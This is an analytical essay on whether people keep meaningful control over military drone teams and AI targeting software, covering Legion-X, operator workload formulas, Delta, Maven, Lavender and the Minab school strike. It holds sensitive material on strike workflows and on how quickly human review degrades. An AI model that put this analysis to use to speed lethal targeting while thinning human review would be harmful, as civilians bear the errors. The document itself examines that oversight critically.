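Before the Paris fair, Elbit Systems (2022) invited customers to watch live video from a trial area in Israel, where seven drones and two ground vehicles would carry out missions in open country and in a town. The demonstration would include "strike capability". Williams describes the machines working with ground troops to survey a mock urban area before an assault. The operator's screen showed the machines' tracks on a map, with video feeds in smaller windows.

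He does not describe a strike or say who would have approved one. The event is decent evidence that the software could plan and display a mission for several machines at once, following Elbit's script on ground the company had chosen.

A reporter attended the next demonstration, held in a dry field in central Israel in the summer of 2023. Breaking Defense's *Legion-X* (2023) dates it to 10 July in the text and to June in a photo caption. Large quadcopters rose one by one from containers and flew off to scan a nearby field. Two Rook vehicles rolled forward. One released a tethered drone, and the other, which carried a machine gun, prepared to aim at a possible threat, though the report does not mention it firing. The drones also dropped fist-sized sensors disguised as rocks or moss.

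A drone followed a white vehicle from above. In another scene, a person on foot played the target, and the drone picked him out on screen. The flying and tracking were real, but the drone simulated the attack by releasing a non-lethal munition close to him.

The report doesn't establish who ordered the drop. Elbit told the audience that it wanted to keep the operator in the loop while reducing the mental burden, which could describe an operator who studied the video before approving the drop or one who pressed a button when the software drew a box around the man. Neither account gives the number of staff who stood by to take over if something went wrong, which makes it hard to judge a demonstration of one person controlling many machines.

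### Israeli orders, Dominion-X and FUSE

On 3 December 2024 Israel's defence ministry announced contracts with Elbit worth about $40 million for drones that could work in "seek and strike swarms" and for small attack drones for cities. The ministry did not name the systems, but Lappin (2024), in *Israel orders Elbit UAVs for ground forces*, thinks they probably include drones that use Legion-X. The main one, Thor, is a 21-kilogram quadcopter that folds up for carrying in backpacks, and Elbit had recently announced a version that can drop up to six bomblets. Lappin's inference is reasonable because the ministry's wording closely matches Elbit's. But outsiders cannot tell from the order whether soldiers use the drones in groups or fly them one at a time.

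Elbit announced a successor called Dominion-X on 18 February 2025. Mönch's *Elbit Systems unveils Dominion-X* lists faster target recognition, homing onto a locked target and "autonomous decision-making for each platform" among the system's features. Elbit itself rated Dominion-X at the top of a nine-step scale of technical maturity, the level for systems proven in real operations.

Much of Dominion-X looks like the older Legion-X. Elbit Systems' *HuntAIR-X* (2025) describes a kit that uses Dominion-X to manage five drones, four observers and one for target acquisition, over one square kilometre. The Legion-X kit kept the same number in the air. Legion-X also already had decision software on board each machine, so Dominion-X may be partly a new name for the same system.

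In 2026 Elbit gathered this work into a business called FUSE. In May FUSE bought Bluewhite, an Israeli company that makes self-driving systems for off-road vehicles, according to Ynet's *Elbit’s FUSE buys Bluewhite to expand ground robotics and autonomy portfolio*. On 9 September FUSE presented its range under the slogan "One2Many". In *One2Many* (2026), Elbit Systems claims more than a million operational flight hours, over 100,000 hours of autonomous ground operation, and deliveries of thousands of drones and hundreds of ground vehicles. It says customers in Israel, the United States and Europe have these systems in service.

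The totals are plausible. If Elbit has delivered 5,000 drones, each would need to have flown only 200 hours. But the totals don't show how long one operator supervised several machines at once, and Elbit has not given that figure. It calls the ground hours "autonomous" and the flight hours only "operational", so the million flight hours could include time when a soldier flew a single drone by hand.

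### Is Legion-X a swarm?

Elbit calls its groups swarms, a term that means more than "many drones". *Swarm Robotics*, a 2020 study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli for the UN's disarmament research institute, defines a swarm as robots that "coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal". The definition does not depend on the number of robots, so two that divide a search between themselves could qualify. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics, but they were not a swarm in this sense because an external computer commanded each one and the drones made no decisions.

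A centrally planned group and a swarm respond differently when a machine fails. If one of four observers crashes in a centrally planned group, the operator's station detects the loss, draws new routes and sends them to the other three. In a swarm, the remaining three can reassign the work themselves, for example by auction. If one could reach the unsearched area in 25 seconds and the others would need 40 and 70, the first gets the job. Both responses would look the same to a bystander.

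Elbit's description of Legion-X meets the strict definition. Each machine carries software that lets it "collaborate with other swarm members", and the machines can communicate directly with one another, even without a constant connection to the operator's station. But the company also describes a program that plots every route from one place, and in 2026 it advertised "centralized coordination". Both descriptions can be true if Legion-X mixes methods, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli expect real systems to do.

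On the evidence so far, Legion-X is a centrally planned team that may also be able to act as a swarm. A convincing test of swarming would cut the link to the operator's station, disable one drone and record whether the others covered its area. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 account of the public demonstrations mentions such a test.

When one station makes all the assignments, the operator can in principle see and change each one. If the machines reassign work among themselves, the operator may learn of a change only after it has happened, or not at all if the link is down.

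### How many machines can one person supervise?

Roboticists have a simple formula for this, which they call fan-out. It goes back to Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*:

Machines per person = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each check takes) + 1

Suppose a drone can work alone for 60 seconds before it needs attention, and each check takes 15 seconds. While the first drone works alone, the operator has time to check four others, for a total of five. The "+ 1" in the formula is the first drone.

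An attack decision takes longer than a glance at a route. If every check is an attack decision that takes 60 seconds, the number of drones one operator can handle falls to two.

| Situation | Time left alone | Time per check | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine checks only | 60 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 |
| Every check is an attack decision | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 2 |
| One check in five is an attack decision | 60 seconds | 24 seconds on average | 3.5 |
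| Routine checks, each starting 15 seconds late | 60 seconds | 30 seconds with the delay | 3 |

Xtend, another Israeli drone company, gives similar numbers. Its co-founder Matteo Shapira told Janes that three to five drones were the "sweet spot" between autonomy and human cognition, according to Rozouvan in *Lockheed Martin integrates MDCX with Xtend's XOS for unmanned control*. If each check takes 15 seconds, that range implies drones that can work alone for 30 to 60 seconds. The match is encouraging but proves little, because the times in the table are invented and Shapira did not cite an experiment. Xtend's system was limited to five drones at the time, and he expected the next version to allow more.

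An average also doesn't show the delays caused by an attack decision. If the operator with five drones and 15-second checks spends 60 seconds deciding about a possible target, each of the other four drones waits 45 seconds longer for its next check. If a second drone finds a target at the same moment and that decision also takes 60 seconds, the last three wait 90 seconds longer. Simultaneous finds are likely to happen often, because enemy soldiers and vehicles tend to be found together.

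Cummings and Mitchell measured such delays in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). They had 12 people, mostly officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The amount of help from the computer varied between participants. Adding the waiting time to the formula lowered the estimate of how many drones one person could handle by 36 to 67 percent.

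Drones lost far more time because the operator hadn't noticed they needed attention than because they were waiting in a queue. Even the most automated version, which armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, showed the 36 percent drop. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people tested each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the simple formula clearly gives too high a number.

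Perkins, Johnson and colleagues found the same bias in *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) and suggested another cause. The formula uses the time a machine can manage alone, but people act on their own estimate of that time. An operator who doesn't trust a drone and checks it every 30 seconds can supervise only three drones, even if each could have managed alone for 60 seconds. An operator who trusts the drones too much will find out about problems late.

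### A hundred robots

American researchers have had one person supervise far more than five machines. In the last field exercise of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one commander supervised 100 ground and air robots at an Army urban training site. Julie Adams and her colleagues analysed the commander's workload in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). Adams said that the workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commander completed the missions, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the programme that set out to put more than 150 vehicles under one operator.

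If a commander checks 100 robots one at a time, for 15 seconds each, every robot has to operate alone for almost 25 minutes between checks. The commander can avoid this by giving each task to a group. With 20 robots to a group, there are only five groups to check, which one person can comfortably manage according to the formula. But the number in the formula is now the number of groups, and nobody is checking the individual robots.

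The result is good evidence that one person can direct a very large group of robots through an exercise, but weaker evidence about directing attacks, because mistaken decisions at a training site don't kill anyone. A few minutes of overload might be acceptable while robots map a street, but in combat the commander could be approving strikes during that time.

### Commanding a goal instead of a machine

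*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating military operations, describes the aim as moving people from continuous piloting to setting goals and constraints, handling exceptions and authorising actions. People keep the decisions that seem to matter most, but piloting gives them knowledge they use in those decisions.

A pilot who has watched one street for ten minutes may have seen a child go into a house. An operator running several drones, who was watching another drone's video at the time, gets only an alert, a label and a view of a closed door. Both have the same authority to refuse the attack, but the operator doesn't know that a child went inside.

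Programmers also define the words in an operator's order. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of telling a swarm to go to an area, look for "red things" and form a protective boundary around them. A programmer must first define "red thing" and "boundary". Likewise, a Legion-X operator who picks a mission from a list accepts definitions that engineers wrote months earlier, perhaps for a different town.

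In January 2026 the US military opened a $100 million contest for an "orchestrator", software that turns spoken or written English into commands for many drones. Language models have made this far more practical than it was in 2020, when Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order such as "take that hill". But an order can still be unclear. "Clear the building" might mean searching every room or attacking everyone inside, and a soldier who was unsure would ask.

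The operator also gives up control over which machine does what. In one arrangement that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe, a person chooses the target and authorises the swarm to attack it, and the swarm selects which of its members will do so, based on distance and payload. If the nearest armed machine carries a bomblet and the next nearest a machine gun, that selection could determine whether people in the next room survive. An operator can judge that risk only if the screen shows the weapon and the direction of attack before the operator approves it.

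Swarms also change how flights are planned. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 tiny drones released from an aircraft, its planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. None existed, because the drones work out their paths as they fly, so the planners had to define a box of airspace and let the drones move freely inside it. The box mainly helps camera drones avoid collisions, but it would be one of the few controls left on armed drones that could attack without approval.

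Even a group's designers find it hard to predict what it will do inside its box. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for working out a swarm's behaviour from the rules its members follow. Testers can examine each robot thoroughly and still be surprised by how 50 of them behave together. Choosing from a library of tested group behaviours makes the outcome more predictable, but these behaviours work badly in situations their designers did not foresee.

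Commanding a goal does help human control in one major way, by freeing the operator's time. Suppose the drones in a group need no supervision in flight, and each reports one possible target every ten minutes. An operator with five drones has two minutes for each report. With ten drones, the operator has one minute for each report and no time for anything else. Studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite found that people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70 percent of the time. In this example, an operator who takes one minute per report would pass that level with more than seven drones.

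Elbit advertises that Dominion-X can coordinate an "unlimited number" of drones. The software may be able to do this, but with 20 drones the operator in this example would have 30 seconds for each possible target.

Armies still have reasons to add drones. In May 2026 the American company Shield AI announced that it would put its software on LUCAS, a US attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed-136, so that teams of them could work together under one operator. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the company said the work would shorten the time from detection to action.

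## Software that proposes targets: Delta, Maven and Israel's systems

Headquarters staff, like an operator with too many drones, can run short of time. They receive far more video, satellite pictures and radio intercepts from across an army than they can study, so armed forces use software to sort the material. A decision support system is software that finds possible targets, ranks them or matches them with weapons, and leaves the order to attack to a person. This is control by approval, whether or not the software counts as part of a weapon.

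The mistakes a program can make depend on its job. One that finds targets can label a farm truck as a rocket launcher, while one that matches targets with weapons can propose a bomb large enough to destroy a neighbouring house. The officer who approves the attack has to catch either mistake, often on the same screen that shows the proposal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term more broadly and argues that similar software could plan ammunition deliveries and daily air sorties.

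### Delta, from a volunteers' map to an army's network

Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made to help soldiers in the eastern Donbas region see what was in front of them. According to CSIS, it grew one application at a time, as soldiers needed to keep drones out of one another's way, tell friend from foe, stream video and send secure messages. It now takes in data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, electronic-warfare receivers and allied intelligence. Civilians can report sightings through a chatbot called eVorog. Janes reports that in August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, as defence minister, signed a decree putting Delta into use at all levels of the armed forces.

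Russian military theorists consider Delta a clear Ukrainian advantage. Russia is now building an equivalent called Svod, and its drone units already use Glaz/Groza, a set of tools that came largely from civilians. CSIS reports that Russia has in effect shelved a 20-year-old, top-down project in favour of these systems.

*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a press account of Delta, describes one attack. A duty officer in an assault regiment entered a Russian soldier's coordinates, and a diamond appeared on the digital map of every unit in the area. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

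The officer put this target on the map, and the software quickly shared it with other teams. This still affects human control, because unless the marker shows how sure the officer was and when someone last saw the target, the other teams must either trust the officer or check with their own cameras.

Delta uses AI mainly to analyse video. Its Vezha module collects live drone feeds, which operators can study and mark themselves. A program called Avengers searches the feeds for Russian equipment. In September 2024, Ukrainian officials said it was identifying up to 12,000 pieces a week, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that Delta carried more than 75,000 video streams a day by mid-2026. If each stream lasted half an hour, watching them all would take nearly 4,700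 people working eight-hour shifts.

Shmyhal has said that the automatic detection identifies 70 percent of unique enemy equipment units, in an average of 2.2 seconds, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. The 70 percent figure doesn't show how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, so an officer can't use it to judge how likely a marked vehicle is to be a real target.

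The strike totals don't show this either. Troops logged 200,218 hits in June 2026, almost twice as many as in January, but the ministry counts only hits on Russian soldiers, vehicles, weapons, shelters and drones. Delta also supports a programme that rewards units for confirmed strikes. This gives units some reason to accept a doubtful marker, although the need to confirm the result reduces that incentive.

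Commanders still decide which targets to attack. CSIS found that engagement decisions "remain squarely in the human domain". But the software's role may grow. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told UNITED24 Media that AI should be able to justify the courses of action it proposes. An officer can check a marked vehicle by looking at the picture, but checking a proposed plan requires knowing what the plan is based on.

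### Maven, from watching video to planning strikes

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 so that software could search surveillance video for objects and people. Google worked on it first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected, and the American data company Palantir took over. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists the core functions of the resulting Maven Smart System as generating targets, matching them with munitions and assessing the damage afterwards.

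Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the Maven Smart System in March 2026. With a few mouse clicks, a user turns an object on the map into a "detection" and moves it into a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action and helps the user choose the best aircraft or weapon for the attack. The user picks one and passes it on for action. Commanders previously had to look at eight or nine separate systems for this, Stanley said in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

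The usual American process involves more people than the demonstration suggests. According to Defense One, which draws on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners and operations staff then turn the result into orders for aircrews.

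If software speeds up only part of this chain, work piles up at the next step. For example, if Maven helps intelligence staff produce 60 proposals an hour and a lawyer needs ten minutes to review each, the headquarters needs ten lawyers to keep up. With fewer, it must accept a queue or a quicker legal review.

CSET reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Many of the other 1,980 were probably moving information from one system to another, but some would have been looking at the targets, and any of them might have noticed a mistake.

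Accuracy figures are scarce and old. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to an Air Force Times report on Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have improved since then, and the figures don't distinguish objects it missed from objects it mislabelled.

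On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. The spending limit on Palantir's contract had already risen from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official who said that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. The Marine Corps widened its access again on 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

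Feinberg wants Maven at the centre of the network that links American sensors, commanders and weapons. CSIS doubts that Maven suits this role, because Palantir built it for intelligence and targeting, not for directing thousands of drones in real time. A former senior defence official raised a different concern in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Maven currently proposes targets and people review them, the official said, and it would be "a big deal" if the military began to do its targeting directly from the platform.

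### What is known about Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American officials have said little about AI in the campaign. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools could turn work that used to take hours or days into seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he did not name any system. Stanley named one in September, when he said that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

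That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. An outsider can't work out how long each target was reviewed from that rate alone, since many teams can work at once and planners may have studied some of the sites for years. The calculation would also require the number of people who checked targets and the number of proposals they rejected, and Cooper and Stanley gave neither.

Press reports, many of which rely on unnamed officials, go further. According to several reports, Maven included Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. The Decoder relays a report that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One writes that Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps coordinate Maven's other modules and simplifies the operator's work. The second account is more convincing, because much of Maven's targeting software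 is older than any language model. The figure of 1,000 is also close to the number of targets that American and Israeli forces reportedly struck in the first 24 hours, so someone may have mistaken a count of strikes for a count of suggestions.

The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the terms of use for its technology, and the company sued. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon has recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role.

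### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. The US government has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base at the site, although American officials have confirmed US involvement to reporters. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

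Public knowledge of the cause therefore comes from leaks. The New York Times reported that the building had once been part of the base, that it was fenced off some time between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Commercial satellite pictures clearly showed the change. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes new entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

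The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the people choosing targets never saw the note because it sat in a system that did not exchange data with theirs. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources described a separate failure, saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

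Both reports can be true. A warning that a file is years old gives an officer a reason to look at a recent picture, but with the analyst's note, the officer would have known what the picture showed.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. This fits the reported origin of the mistake, a database entry that people had failed to update. Defense One argues that Maven also contributed by letting staff move from a database to a strike faster than anyone could check the entries. That is plausible for a day with more than 1,000 strikes, but the target was a fixed site beside a known base, and a slower campaign using the same old entry might have hit it too. The unpublished inquiry could help settle this if it shows who looked at the target before the strike, for how long, and what was on the screen.

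Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He wants armed forces to ask for software features that help prevent civilian harm. If CNN's sources are right, the platform already had one such feature, but officers could click past it. A stricter design would keep a target off the strike list until someone had attached a recent picture.

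### Why most flags can be wrong when the software is good

The mistake at Minab reportedly began with an old record. Software that searches live images can make a different kind of mistake. It can raise many false alarms, because most of what it looks at is not a target.

Suppose a program examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military and 9,900 are civilian. If it finds 90 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of the civilian ones, it flags 90 military vehicles and 198 civilian ones.

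Share of flags that are correct = 90 ÷ (90 + 198) ≈ 31%

More than two-thirds of the flags are wrong, although the program classifies 98 percent of the vehicles correctly. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 99 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

Human reviewers are supposed to remove the wrong flags, and how well they do this depends on how much time they have. In this example, a careful reviewer who spends ten minutes on each flag catches 90 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 5 percent of the right ones. A hurried reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each catches 20 percent of the wrong ones and rejects 1 percent of the right ones.

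| Review | Working time for 288 flags | Military vehicles approved | Civilian vehicles approved | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Hurried | 96 minutes | 89 | 158 | 36% |
| Careful | 48 hours | 86 | 20 | 81% |

The hurried reviewer has formally approved every target, but the list is hardly better than the software's original. The careful review takes 30 times as long, or a full shift for six people, and still leaves 20 civilian vehicles on the list. A second reviewer could remove most of those, but only by consulting different evidence, because someone who looks at the same blurred picture will tend to make the same mistake.

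Engineers could also make the software stricter. If it found only 70 percent of the military vehicles but wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of the others, it would produce 70 correct flags and 20 wrong ones, so about 78 percent would be correct before anyone checked them. The army would miss 20 more military vehicles, so a commander under attack may prefer the looser setting.

The location matters even more than the setting. On a road near the front where half of the 10,000 vehicles are military, the original program would flag 4,500 vehicles correctly and 100 wrongly, so 98 percent of its flags would be correct. Officers who have learned to trust the software there could be badly misled in a city, and so could allies who borrow Ukraine's experience. Britain signed an agreement on 24 August 2026 that gives it access to Avengers data for training AI models, and is considering using the data for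 target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). The British couldn't use a good score on pictures from the Ukrainian front to predict how many wrong flags they would get in a place full of civilian traffic.

The flags also become less reliable as the army destroys real targets. If it destroys 90 of the 100 military vehicles and runs the program again, the program will find nine of the remaining ten and flag the same 198 civilian vehicles. Only 4 percent of the flags are then correct, or 30 percent after careful review. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that his list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Most of those targets were probably sites that analysts already knew, so these percentages don't apply directly, but a headquarters that keeps using its software to find new targets at that stage should expect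 a growing share of them to be wrong.

### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used two such programs in Gaza, the Gospel for buildings and other structures and, according to former users, Lavender for people. The military has acknowledged the Gospel, saying on its website in November 2023 that the program quickly extracts intelligence and recommends targets to an analyst, and that the aim was a complete match between the recommendation and the analyst's own identification. A complete match could mean that the software is excellent, but it could also mean that analysts have stopped checking its recommendations.

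Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system generated 100 a day during the war of May 2021.

The allegations about Lavender come mainly from *‘Lavender’*, an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine in April 2024. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

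An error rate of 10 percent here means that one in ten of the people marked was not a militant. If that rate held for all 37,000, the software wrongly marked 3,700 people. Gaza had about 2.2 million inhabitants, so this would be fewer than two in every thousand non-militants. That would be impressive by the usual standards of machine learning, but it would still have put thousands of people on a list of potential targets by mistake.

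The rate may not have held for the whole list. The officers said the number of people marked depended on where the army set the threshold, and a lower threshold brings in more doubtful cases. A check of several hundred names measures accuracy only at the threshold used at the time.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Checking only that the target is a man would catch even fewer mistakes than the hurried review in the table, because it removes only the women whom the software has marked by mistake. It would pass a male civil defence worker or a man who had inherited a militant's phone, both examples the officers gave.

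A 90 percent success rate also does not count the people near the target, such as his children, who could be killed even when the software identified him correctly. The officers told Abraham that the army often attacked marked men at home at night with their families there, and that early in the war it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the program as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must independently check that each target meets the rules.

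Some later evidence weakens the denial. In April 2024 The Guardian reported on a recording of a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine-learning tool that started with known members of a group and found others who resembled them, and said the military had used it in Gaza in 2021. He also said people made the decisions, but his account is hard to reconcile with a claim that no such system exists. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day but said it followed the law.

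The 10 percent and 20-second figures still depend on the officers' word. The officers had direct knowledge, and their account reflects badly on their own conduct, which makes it more believable. But six people can't show how every unit worked, and some analysts may have checked much more thoroughly. The military's reply relies mostly on its directives, but an officer could still spend only 20 seconds on an independent check that a directive requires. Both accounts could be tested against the software's records if these include when an analyst opened each name, what else the analyst consulted and how often analysts rejected a name.

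## Is a person who can stop a system in control of it?

An analyst who looks at a suggested target for 20 seconds has the same power to reject it as one who looks for ten minutes, but seems to have less control over the attack. Campaigners and philosophers say the first analyst lacks meaningful human control, a standard that requires people to understand, direct and answer for each use of force.

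The argument for the standard has three steps:

1. A person controls an attack only if they know enough about the target and its surroundings, have time to judge, can prevent the attack, and will answer for the result.
2. Some systems remove at least one of these conditions and leave the person in place.
3. A person can therefore be present, and even hold the stop button, without being in control.

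The third step follows from the first two, and it is easy to find cases that support the second.

| What control requires | A case where it is missing | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A bystander is a few pixels wide on a drone operator's screen | Abort the attack |
| Time | An air defence operator has five seconds for each incoming missile | Veto a launch |
| Power to prevent the attack | A pilot loses the link after locking a drone onto a building | Watch through another drone |
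| Answerability | A commander assumes the programmers checked the software, and they assume the commander will | Order or cancel the attack |

Critics mostly dispute the first step. They doubt that control requires all four conditions, or that anyone must meet them at the moment of the attack.

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36 (2016), a British group that campaigns against harm from weapons, says it coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It developed the idea in response to British policy. Its 2013 paper *Killer Robots* quotes a minister's promise that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 defence ministry document said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be legal. The group pointed out that someone always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so a promise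 of "human control" without further detail rules out very little.

In 2013 it asked for enough information about the target and the area, a positive action by a person to start each attack, and accountability for the outcome. By 2016 it had added that the technology must be predictable, reliable and understandable to its users, and that people may need a way to intervene if a weapon operates for a long time.

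Article 36 starts from two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. The other is that someone who presses "fire" because a computer tells them to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control. The group leaves open how much more than that is needed for control. Critics call the word "meaningful" vague. The group largely agrees, and says "sufficient" or "effective" would be just as vague until governments define what the control must consist of.

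People often shorten "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control", which is less precise. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that the shorter phrase could refer to control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. A commander who can ground a whole fleet of drones controls the weapons but may know nothing about any one strike.

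Article 36 accepts that a single attack may hit several objects. But it fears that autonomy will broaden the meaning of "an attack" until, for example, a week-long search of a province counts as one. The commander's approval on the first morning would then cover everything the weapons hit.

### Responding to reasons, and someone who understands

The most developed theory of meaningful human control comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, they draw on work about when people are responsible for their own actions. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to go out and help a stranger in the street but be unable to do it, so their behaviour does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people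 decide and act, and ask whether that whole process responds to reasons.

Their first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a commander wants to spare children, for example, the attack would have to stop if children were there. A drone that correctly hits an army lorry fails this condition if it would also have hit an ambulance parked in the same spot.

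Good results can hide such a failure. The two philosophers describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but only because most of the wolf photographs showed snow. It would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. To find such a fault in a weapon, testers would need to vary the background as well as the target.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person does not have to be present when the system acts. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is still responsible for having chosen to drink and drive.

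On this theory, a stop button is neither enough for control nor always necessary. An operator who has one may not be able to tell when to press it, while a commander who thoroughly understands a weapon may control it without being able to recall it. Control also doesn't make an attack right, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a crime can meet both conditions.

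The theory requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons but, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge, leaves open which reasons are relevant. A Harpy responds to its commander's reason for destroying radars, but it cannot respond to a reason for sparing a bus parked beside one. Anyone who thinks the second reason is relevant will conclude that the commander lacks control.

### Can a person exercise control before launch?

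Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, argues that the important judgement can come before launch, as it does with a missile that nobody can recall. His example is a future version of the Air Force's uncrewed wingmen, sent into a war zone with authority to attack enemy bombers. If tests had shown that the software identified those bombers accurately, he says, the commander who authorised the mission would have exercised human judgement and would answer for the result. He expects an autonomous tank to need much more supervision because it would face more varied situations and targets.

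The US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because many existing weapons would fall short of it. This is a serious objection because gunners cannot call back a shell, yet few people would say that they have no control over it.

The gunners, however, know roughly where the shell will land, and it lands soon after they fire. Article 36 argues that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer operation always mean less control, because the commander can predict less. A simple model shows how quickly this happens. If civilians arrive at random, the chance that at least one group arrives while a weapon is searching is:

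Chance of an arrival = 1 − e^(−arrivals per km² per hour × area × hours)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The table assumes that a group of civilians enters each square kilometre once every ten hours on average.

| Area searched | Time | Chance that civilians arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 3 minutes | 0.5% |
| 1 km² | 2 hours | 18% |
| 10 km² | 2 hours | 86% |

Even if a commander took equal care over all three launches and began each with perfect knowledge of the area, that knowledge would very likely still be accurate when the weapon struck only in the first case. Judgement before launch can therefore amount to control if the commander's knowledge stays accurate for as long as the weapon is looking for a target.

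The two sides partly agree here. Horowitz thinks autonomous weapons are easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, and Article 36 accepts that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land. They differ most over who should check that a particular battlefield is clean enough. Horowitz relies on the Pentagon's reviews and on commanders, while Article 36 wants an international standard.

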